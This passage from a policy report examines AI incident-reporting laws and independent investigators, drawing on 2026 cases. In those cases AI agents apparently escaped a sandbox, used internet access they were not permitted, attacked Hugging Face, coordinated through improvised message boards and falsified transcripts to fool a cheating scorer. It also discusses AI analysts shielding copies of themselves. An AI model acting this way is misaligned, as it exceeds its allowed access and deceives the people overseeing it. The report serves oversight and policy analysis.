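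Using AI analysts from a different developer would reduce the risk that a model excuses or protects other copies of itself. OpenAI might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run an openly available model on OpenAI's premises. Models from different developers may still share blind spots, because developers use similar training methods. Investigators could measure those blind spots by planting known examples of deception among the transcripts and counting how many each analyst finds. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts, including some in which the analysts found nothing.

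Finally, a developer that withdraws a dangerous model should keep a sealed copy of it, the test environment and the settings. Investigators could then run the model on an isolated network without returning it to ordinary use. OpenAI encrypted its main model, so it may still be able to provide a copy. Even a few hundred reruns with solvable tasks would show whether the agents cheat only when a task is impossible.

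## What must AI developers report, how fast and to whom?

Nobody outside a company can secure the records of an incident, or ask to rerun the agent, until they hear about the incident. American chemical companies must tell the Chemical Safety Board within hours of a serious accident. AI developers are now subject to reporting laws too, but those laws don't cover most of the incidents that came to light in 2026.

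### The eight-hour rule for chemical plants

The CSB's *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2020), codified at 40 CFR Part 1604, requires a company to report within eight hours any accidental release that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or does at least $1 million of property damage. The report need only give the place and time, a short description, the chemicals involved and, if known, the numbers of dead and injured. A company that has already made a legally required report to the National Response Center's hotline can send the CSB the reference number instead.

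The company can correct its report without penalty for 30 days, and for another 60 if it explains the delay. It therefore has little reason to wait to report until it is sure of every fact. If it doesn't report at all, the board refers the case to the EPA, which can pursue civil or criminal penalties.

Congress told the board to write this rule in 1990, and the board did so thirty years later. CSB's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020) gives the history. The board didn't open until 1998, and then relied on news coverage and companies' calls to the hotline under other laws to learn of accidents. Government watchdogs urged it to write the rule in 2004 and 2008. In 2009 it asked the public about four possible approaches and received 27 comments, but it proposed no rule for another ten years. Air Alliance Houston and other plaintiffs sued the board, and in February 2019 a judge gave it 12 months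 to finish.

The old arrangement had worked badly. The board reviewed 1,923 accidents from 2009 to mid-2019 that killed or hospitalized someone, and found matching hotline reports for only 253 (13%). Even in those cases, it had usually heard about the accident from the news first. Some of the laws behind the hotline require a call only for releases above a certain quantity, although smaller releases can also kill.

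Companies objected that the new rule would duplicate other reports and produce more data than the CSB could handle. The CSB expected about 200 reports a year, each taking 15 minutes, and estimated that they would cost industry a total of $1,860 a year, not counting the time companies would spend learning the rule. It now publishes the reports in a database that it updates every quarter, though without a running total, and has issued four volumes of incident reports.

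The rule works partly because its triggers are easy to check. A plant manager usually knows within hours whether someone has gone to hospital, and can report it without knowing what caused the accident. But the rule doesn't cover near misses, so the thinning wall of the tank at Longview wasn't reportable under it until the tank ruptured.

### The laws on AI

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. As Sidhu and colleagues set it out, any one of four things counts:

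- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result. (The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets that level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
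- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

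Two articles of the Act impose reporting duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 matters more to frontier developers because it covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It requires them to report "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days.

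| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical rule | Death, hospital admission or $1 million in property damage | 8 hours | Chemical Safety Board | Civil or criminal penalties, through the EPA | Not covered |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation | Only through the deception clause |
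| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only through the deception clause |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | Not covered |
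| EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | European AI Office | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Largely not covered |

California's attorney general enforces the penalty, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Large developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These assessments cover what might happen, so a company can comply without describing any particular incident.

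An incident report under California's SB 53 needs to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough for a first notice, and roughly as much as a chemical company submits. But the Chemical Safety Board can follow up with a site visit and a subpoena, whereas SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services neither power.

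### Was the attack on Hugging Face reportable?

Three of California's four clauses clearly don't cover OpenAI's July incident, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. One of the three, on loss of control, would have applied if someone had been hurt. OpenAI meant its agents to stay offline, and they broke into another company, which most people would call losing control of them.

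That leaves the deception clause, which requires a developer to report only if all its conditions hold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined these conditions in July, before much was public. The evidence published in August allows firmer conclusions about some of them.

1. **Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** Yes. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later found show that some of them had.
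2. **Did they do it to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring?** Probably. They wanted to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check for cheating. OpenAI could reply that a scorer grades work and doesn't control anything, and that this particular check did not exist.
3. **Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour?** Probably. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The words "this behavior" in the law favour the narrower reading.
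4. **Did it demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?** This is doubtful. Arnold and Llerena thought it the hardest condition to meet, because almost any gain in capability increases the risk somewhat, and this incident did limited financial damage. On the other side, about 700 agents cooperated for days in attacking a real company, and few people had expected that from current models.

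The attack was therefore arguably reportable, but OpenAI had a reasonable case for not reporting it, and the state sided with the company. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned 16 days later about the falsified transcripts, which bear directly on the only clause that could apply. The office did not revise its position in a statement for a September Mission Local article, saying that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. The same article reports that the law did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed either.

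Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to a model taking a hacking test inside a laboratory, because the model is not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 is more likely to apply. Under the Code of Practice, developers are to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That argument is stronger for the OpenAI agents that ran on an unreleased research model, as most did, than for those that ran on a public one.

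### Why reporting is still largely voluntary

Arnold and Llerena call incident reporting "almost entirely voluntary", although three states have passed laws requiring it. They have a point, because the reporting threshold is high and the developer decides whether an event meets it, usually with evidence that nobody else has.

The deception clause makes this worse, because a developer may have to investigate thoroughly before it knows whether it has anything to report. Even Wijk and colleagues discovered the successful falsification only on their last visit to OpenAI. A company that investigated less thoroughly might never have found it, and so would have had no duty to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to already know the facts that a report is supposed to reveal. The chemical rule avoids this problem because a hospital admission triggers the duty to report,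 regardless of what caused the admission.

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, which could mean anything from a phone call to a full account. Members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This may be unfair to the developers, because the reporting threshold is so high that a company could comply fully and never file an incident report. But outsiders couldn't distinguish that company from one that ignored the law.

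In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the July incident.

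At a committee hearing in October, California lawmakers questioned company executives (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, says that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Two bills in Congress

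Both federal proposals would require developers to report incidents even if nobody has been hurt. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, about a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Developers would have seven days to notify the Department of Commerce, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) lists the triggers, which include models that attempt to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorised access to weights, and incidents involving potential chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

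Moran's bill covers near misses because an attempt is enough to require a report. It would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Moran put the reporting duty in a separate bill because he thought a narrow proposal would pass more easily than a comprehensive one.

The larger bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It uses California's four categories but drops the injury requirement from two of them, so developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model even if no one is injured. It keeps California's deception clause almost word for word.

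A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to form "a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. An earlier draft allowed 15 days. If the incident put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Other reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and members of the public could also submit reports. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day of delay counting as a new violation.

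The 72-hour deadline could have made a difference in July. Around 4 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software library. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if this qualified, a report would have been due by about 7 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests that day, and agents entered Hugging Face's production systems four days later. A stricter reading would put the deadline in late May or early June, because by then an internal team had noticed agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to.

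I doubt a government official would have read such a report and stopped the tests within four days. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and it gives the officials who receive reports no power to investigate. The requirement would probably have helped more inside OpenAI, because leaders who had to approve a letter to the Department of Commerce would have learned about the agents' message board before testing restarted.

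Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. The FRONTIER Act would also override the state reporting laws. That would be an improvement if the federal duty works, because its triggers are broader than California's. But if a court struck down the federal duty and left the override in force, developers might have no reporting duty under American law.

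### How low should the threshold be?

A high reporting threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but the government hears mostly about disasters it would have heard about anyway. Lowering the threshold brings in early warnings along with many reports that turn out to be insignificant, so the chemical companies' worry about too much data applies here too.

The case for a lower reporting threshold is clearest when model weights are stolen. A developer may discover the theft within days but cannot see what the thief does with the model afterwards. If the law requires a report only after someone is injured, the developer may never learn that a report is due. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that three conditions together justify a report before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without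 action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tested them on ten incidents. Five qualified for a full response and two for an alert, including one in which an autonomous agent pursued its own goals. The other three qualified for neither. The researchers themselves label one of these three, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a near miss. Their criteria include a special test for near misses, so even people who set out to catch such events can disagree about which ones matter.

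Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that judge every incident separately. They want AI rules to follow EU financial rules, which require banks to group computer failures that share a root cause and assess them as one. This would suit what happened at OpenAI, where agents improvised message boards in May, June and July. Someone looking at any one of the early boards could reasonably have called it a minor problem, as the on-call staff seem to have done in June, but three in three months would have been harder to dismiss.

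*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the broadest trigger for reporting. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. This definition includes near misses. For example, if a developer has claimed that its model cannot help an amateur break into a computer network, and it turns out that the model can, the developer would have to report this even if nobody has tried it on a real target.

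The idea is attractive because the developer commits itself in advance and can't easily argue later that an event was unimportant. But a developer could reduce its duties by making vaguer claims, so somebody would have to check the cases. Ortega's regime also begins only with a model's public release. He notes that developers could write such cases for internal models too, but the regime as proposed would not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack.

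Arnold and Llerena put more weight on incidents inside a lab. They expect developers' most capable models to be used internally, often with fewer safeguards, as in July. They would include theft of weights and loss of control, even without harm, as well as events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous capabilities or expose a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports, which companies could aggregate and anonymise.

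They also warn that if a developer has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by assessing less. The law would need to set a minimum standard for those assessments.

The FRONTIER Act also includes a periodic report, in which large developers would summarise the risks from their internal models every three months. Like California's, these summaries concern risks, and the bill doesn't require a count of near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

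The fear that recipients would get too many reports to handle seems exaggerated for serious events. The National Response Center takes about 30,000 calls a year at around eight minutes each, or 4,000 hours, which is the work of two full-time employees. Reading and sorting the reports takes longer, but the recipient doesn't have to investigate each one. The Chemical Safety Board investigates only a small fraction of the accidents it hears about. If AI developers had to report every case in which an agent broke into a system it had no permission to use, the cases known from 2026 would have produced perhaps a dozen reports.

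The fear is more reasonable for attempts, which Moran's bill covers. Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts but confirmed only four serious incidents, and METR's tests alone found more than 100 cases of apparent cheating. If each of these needed a separate report within seven days, officials would soon stop reading the reports and could easily miss a warning like the one in early July.

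Developers should probably have two reporting duties. They should send a short notice within 72 hours when an agent gains access that nobody gave it, when someone steals model weights, or when an agent tampers with the records its developer uses to monitor it. An engineer can usually establish these facts without deciding what the model intended or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Developers could report lesser cases, including failed attempts, in a quarterly count by type, along with the total number of agent runs so that officials could calculate a rate.

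## How independent does an AI incident investigator need to be?

Neither California's reporting law nor the FRONTIER Act lets the officials who receive incident reports investigate the incidents. For now, a company investigates itself, invites outsiders on terms it accepts, or answers questions from politicians. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face, with answers due by 1 October, ahead of a planned Senate subcommittee investigation. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, but few of their staff could interpret an agent's transcript.

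Independence has several parts, and an investigator can manage without some of them. A common complaint about the METR and Redwood investigation is that nobody would accept its terms after a plane crash. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, credits the comparison to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and concludes that AI needs a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence. The complaint is fair about the investigation's scope, but crash investigators do work with manufacturers. When a Boeing aircraft crashes in the United States, Boeing's own engineers usually help examine the wreckage.

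### Seven tests

Each part of independence can be put as a question with a fairly definite answer:

- **Opening:** can the investigator start a case without the company's consent?
- **Scope:** can the investigator add a question halfway through?
- **Evidence:** can the investigator get a document that the company would rather keep?
- **Text:** can the company delete a true sentence?
- **Money:** does an unwelcome conclusion cost the investigator income?
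- **Appointment:** can anybody whom the report criticises get rid of the investigator?
- **Follow-up:** does anyone check a year later whether the recipients did what the report recommended?

The table applies these tests to four designs. INPO is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities run for themselves. The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, on which Congress modelled the CSB.

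| Test | Invited nonprofit (METR at OpenAI) | Accredited private auditor (as proposed) | Industry body (INPO) | Statutory board (CSB, NTSB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Only by invitation | On a schedule, with extra reviews after serious incidents | Yes, among its members | Yes |
| Scope | Within limits that the company sets | Within a common standard, with some freedom to adjust | Yes | Yes |
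| Evidence | Whatever the company agrees to show | Guaranteed only if a law or contract says so | Members cooperate under pressure from their peers | Subpoena |
| Text | Investigators write it, and the company can redact it | Auditors write it, and outsiders may get only a summary | INPO writes it and keeps it from the public | The board writes and publishes it |
| Money | Donors, plus free use of the company's models | The company, directly or through a fund | Member companies | Congress |
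| Appointment | The nonprofit picks its staff, but the company can stop inviting them | The company usually picks the firm, and an accreditor can bar it | A board of utility executives | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Follow-up | Nobody's duty | The next audit | The next plant visit | Staff track each recommendation |

An investigator's control over scope and evidence seems to matter more than who pays it, at least when the payer can't stop paying an investigator over a single report. METR does well on funding, which critics usually ask about first. It relies mainly on donations, has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access. OpenAI could still exclude its own handling of the warnings from the investigation. INPO is funded by the companies it inspects, but it chooses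 what to examine when it arrives.

### How the NTSB uses company experts

In a crash investigation, as in an investigation of an AI developer, the people who best understand the technology work for the company that built it. The NTSB gets access to their knowledge through its party system. After a crash, its investigator in charge invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to take part, typically the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator, takes part by right.

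The parties can send engineers, pilots and mechanics, but not lawyers or insurers. NTSB staff divide them into groups by subject, such as engines or flight operations, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. Members examine the evidence together and check the group's factual notes, so a manufacturer can point out a misread gauge and the pilots' union can dispute the manufacturer's claims.

NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties. A party may submit its own view of the cause, which the NTSB publishes alongside the evidence, but the board members vote on the probable cause. Parties also promise not to release information about the investigation on their own. In June 2024 the NTSB found that Boeing had broken this promise while briefing journalists about a door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were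 producing and barred the company from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

A weakness of this system is that the parties are often the people whom victims will sue, and they know which documents exist. RAND warned about this conflict of interest in a 2000 study and urged the NTSB to draw on more outside experts. Subpoena power doesn't solve the whole problem, because investigators can't compel a company to produce a record it never made. Two months after the door plug blew out, the NTSB's chair told senators that investigators still didn't know who had worked on it at the factory. Boeing said it believed nobody had recorded the work. Investigators would face the same problem with an AI developer that had deleted its logs.

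Even so, the party system would suit AI incidents well. In the July case, OpenAI's researchers could have explained the logs and training, and Hugging Face's engineers could have compared them with their own records. ExploitGym's developers could have explained which tasks were impossible. In Anthropic's case, the parties would have included Irregular, which built the test environments. The parties would have heard each other's accounts without any of them writing the report.

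### An industry that inspects itself

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but operators noticed in time. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had never been warned about the Davis-Besse event, and they took more than two hours to realise the valve was open.

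INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years to evaluate and grade it. The team includes people on loan from other plants. The plant's chief executive gets the grade, other chief executives learn of it at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer takes it into account. The public doesn't see the reports. An executive may find it harder to explain a poor grade to people who run the same kind of plant than to argue with a regulator.

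Peer pressure has limits, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. INPO had identified the problems before the regulator acted, but its criticism had much more effect after the shutdown.

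AI developers have no regulator of that sort, but their industry may get an oversight body of its own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposed body would test models for up to 30 days before release, so it would do little about incidents during internal tests unless somebody widened its remit.

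*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by giving public members a majority on its board, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to fund the writing of safety standards, and industry money to fund shared testing tools. They would also tie multiyear funding to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. That arrangement would probably help an incident investigator more than another public seat on the board.

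### The board that ended with a memo

The United States has already tried to create a counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its part-time members were government officials and private security experts, including some technology company executives. The board had no subpoena power and relied on the department for staff.

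The board carried out one excellent investigation. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board reported in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and called the company's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had also published a likely root cause, which it later admitted to the board was inaccurate. It corrected the public account only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board was an outside body with no power to compel Microsoft, and it was able to learn this much because the company cooperated.

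The board's choice of cases was less impressive. Biden's order told it to begin with the events that led to its creation, the Russian espionage campaign known as SolarWinds. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never produced a report on SolarWinds. Because some members were company executives, a company under review might also have to share its secrets with a competitor's executive, unless that member stood aside.

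On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump presidency, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. A memo was enough to end its work, whereas closing the Chemical Safety Board would take an act of Congress. An AI board could be created quickly by executive order, but it would probably last only about as long as the administration in power supported it.

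### Why an audit is not an investigation

An auditor compares a company with a standard, even if nothing has gone wrong. An investigator tries to find out why a particular event happened, and may conclude that the company met every standard but the standards were poor. METR, which has the most experience investigating AI incidents, wrote in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything.

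*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for audits. It proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions. That breadth matters because OpenAI's terms kept METR away from management.

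Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2, with more access and less trust, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do this, or even reach AAL-3. They also propose safeguards for the auditors' independence:

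- auditors would disclose their financial relationships;
- standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient firm;
- people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, in either direction;
- a separate nonprofit would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, like the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, which makes the last safeguard especially welcome.

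In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a much vaguer promise by signing the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' directors would independently review the auditors' reports, according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026).

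On 3 December the White House published deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so whoever drafted this requirement clearly had the July attack in mind. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the published deadlines covers investigating an incident or releasing an auditor's findings.

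*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same government task force had told developers in October to report rogue behaviour by their models. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord's auditors would miss a good deal if they investigated these reports, though they might seem the natural people to do it.

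An auditor works for one client. In July, Hugging Face held part of the evidence and the cloud provider Modal held another part, and an auditor hired by OpenAI would have had no right to see either. Auditors also rely on samples, which are better at catching common failures than rare ones. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and confirmed four serious incidents, so even a sample of a million would most likely have contained none.

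The standard an audit uses can also be a problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) observes that the yearly outside audits OpenAI has planned would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Probably no framework had a rule about hundreds of agents cooperating to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

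The most serious problem is that the auditor may have approved the control that failed. A firm that passed a developer's monitoring system in March will be reluctant to conclude in August that the system was ineffective.

One great advantage of audits is that they can find problems before anyone gets hurt. The contractor who measured the tank at Longview was doing something close to an audit, and found the thin wall ten months before the tank burst. An auditor who had looked through OpenAI's security alerts at the end of June might have asked why leaders hadn't heard about the agents' message board. Auditors could also do the follow-up that invited investigators can't, by returning each year to check whether a developer has made the changes it promised after an incident.

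### Who would do the work?

Only three outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. Opinions differ on how many more people could do this work. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, think the talent already exists at METR, Apollo Research, security companies and the big audit firms, and that a market for licensed verifiers would attract more. Nguyen and colleagues expect skilled people to be the scarcest resource. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), finds no healthy market of verifiers today and proposes that the government do all the examining at first.

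The disagreement is partly about how much work there would be. Examining every model at every developer all year would take a large workforce, but investigating a handful of serious incidents would not. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster than a new private industry could.

Pay is a harder problem. Salaries on the US government's ordinary scale stop a little below $200,000, and experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times that. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete for these researchers because it can't judge a developer's safety arguments without staff who understand current research. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

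An independent investigator would not need a large budget. Twenty-five investigators at $500,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, and ten investigations that used as much computing as the one at OpenAI would add $4 million. The total, before rent and administration, is a little more than the CSB's whole budget and far less than the roughly $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Congress could also charge the developers. ARI proposes routing examination fees through a fund that a regulator controls, capping the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, and rotating the examiners. The investigator could get more people by borrowing staff, as INPO does, provided that nobody investigates their own employer.

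Dependence on future access is harder to fix with money. While METR was investigating four Anthropic incidents in the autumn of 2026, it published an evaluation of a new Anthropic model and two reviews of the company's risk report. If Anthropic took offence at the investigation, METR could lose the other work. There is no sign that this risk has softened METR's findings, and METR has publicly reported weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. But the investigators at OpenAI worried about discouraging future invitations even though no fee was at stake, and a small firm with one large client would worry more.

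### Invitation or statute?

Voluntary access has been fast. METR began reviewing four competing developers in February 2026 and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by May. The companies even let METR read their internal models' unedited reasoning. The CSB, by contrast, opened seven years after Congress created it. Legislators can also learn from early investigations what a law should require; before August, few would have thought to demand a time stamp on every action that an agent takes.

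A company is least likely to invite outside investigators when it expects them to find negligence, and if it does invite them, it can rule out awkward questions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* therefore wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary, whenever an incident passed a set level of severity.

A statutory board avoids this by opening its own cases. Freedman and Hadfield, who favour licensed verifiers over a single board, argue that the public knows about the 2026 break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents, but slightly unfair to Hugging Face, which announced the attack first. A board would still depend on the reporting duty to hear about such cases, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission to investigate them.

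The strongest reply is that the president may still control a board that is independent of the companies, as the CSB's empty seats show. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Governments also test AI models themselves, and one of the 2026 incidents happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A board inside an agency that runs such tests could have to investigate that agency.

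Better drafting would solve some of these problems. Congress could let members serve until their successors arrive, as NTSB members can, and fund the board with a levy on developers that doesn't need renewing every year. It could also keep the board separate from the agencies that test models. But the law can't make a hostile president nominate good people, which is a reason for donors to keep funding METR even if a board exists.

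A board is worth having for the most serious incidents, but it would take years to build, and developers could agree to better terms for investigations now. A proposal for Utah is a modest precedent. The state exempts some companies from certain rules while they try out AI products, and the Aspen Policy Academy wants those companies to pledge in advance to publish the findings of any incident investigation, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Frontier developers could sign a similar pledge now, while none of them knows who will have the next incident. They would name the outside investigators, promise to preserve records and let the investigators set the scope. Congress could later make these terms mandatory. Under such a pledge, an outside investigator could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the test run continue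 on 27 June.

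## What should stay confidential and what should be published?

OpenAI's on-call staff would probably want to know who would read their answers before answering investigators' questions. If a court could read them, the company's lawyers would advise staff to keep them short. But if nobody outside the investigation could read them, a company that the agents had attacked might never learn who was at fault. Other industries protect some material and publish the rest. What to protect depends on the kind of secret and on who would be hurt if it came out.

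### Four kinds of sensitive material

AI developers guard their training methods more closely than their other trade secrets. If OpenAI published how it trained the research model behind most of the July attack, competitors could copy whatever made the model useful. But the training may also explain why the agents were so willing to cheat. Keeping it secret therefore harms other developers, who may be making the same mistake, and the companies that those developers' agents might attack next. The lesson usually concerns only a small part of the training, though. Other developers need to know, for example, that a particular reward taught agents to cheat, but they don't need to know how the rest of the model was trained.

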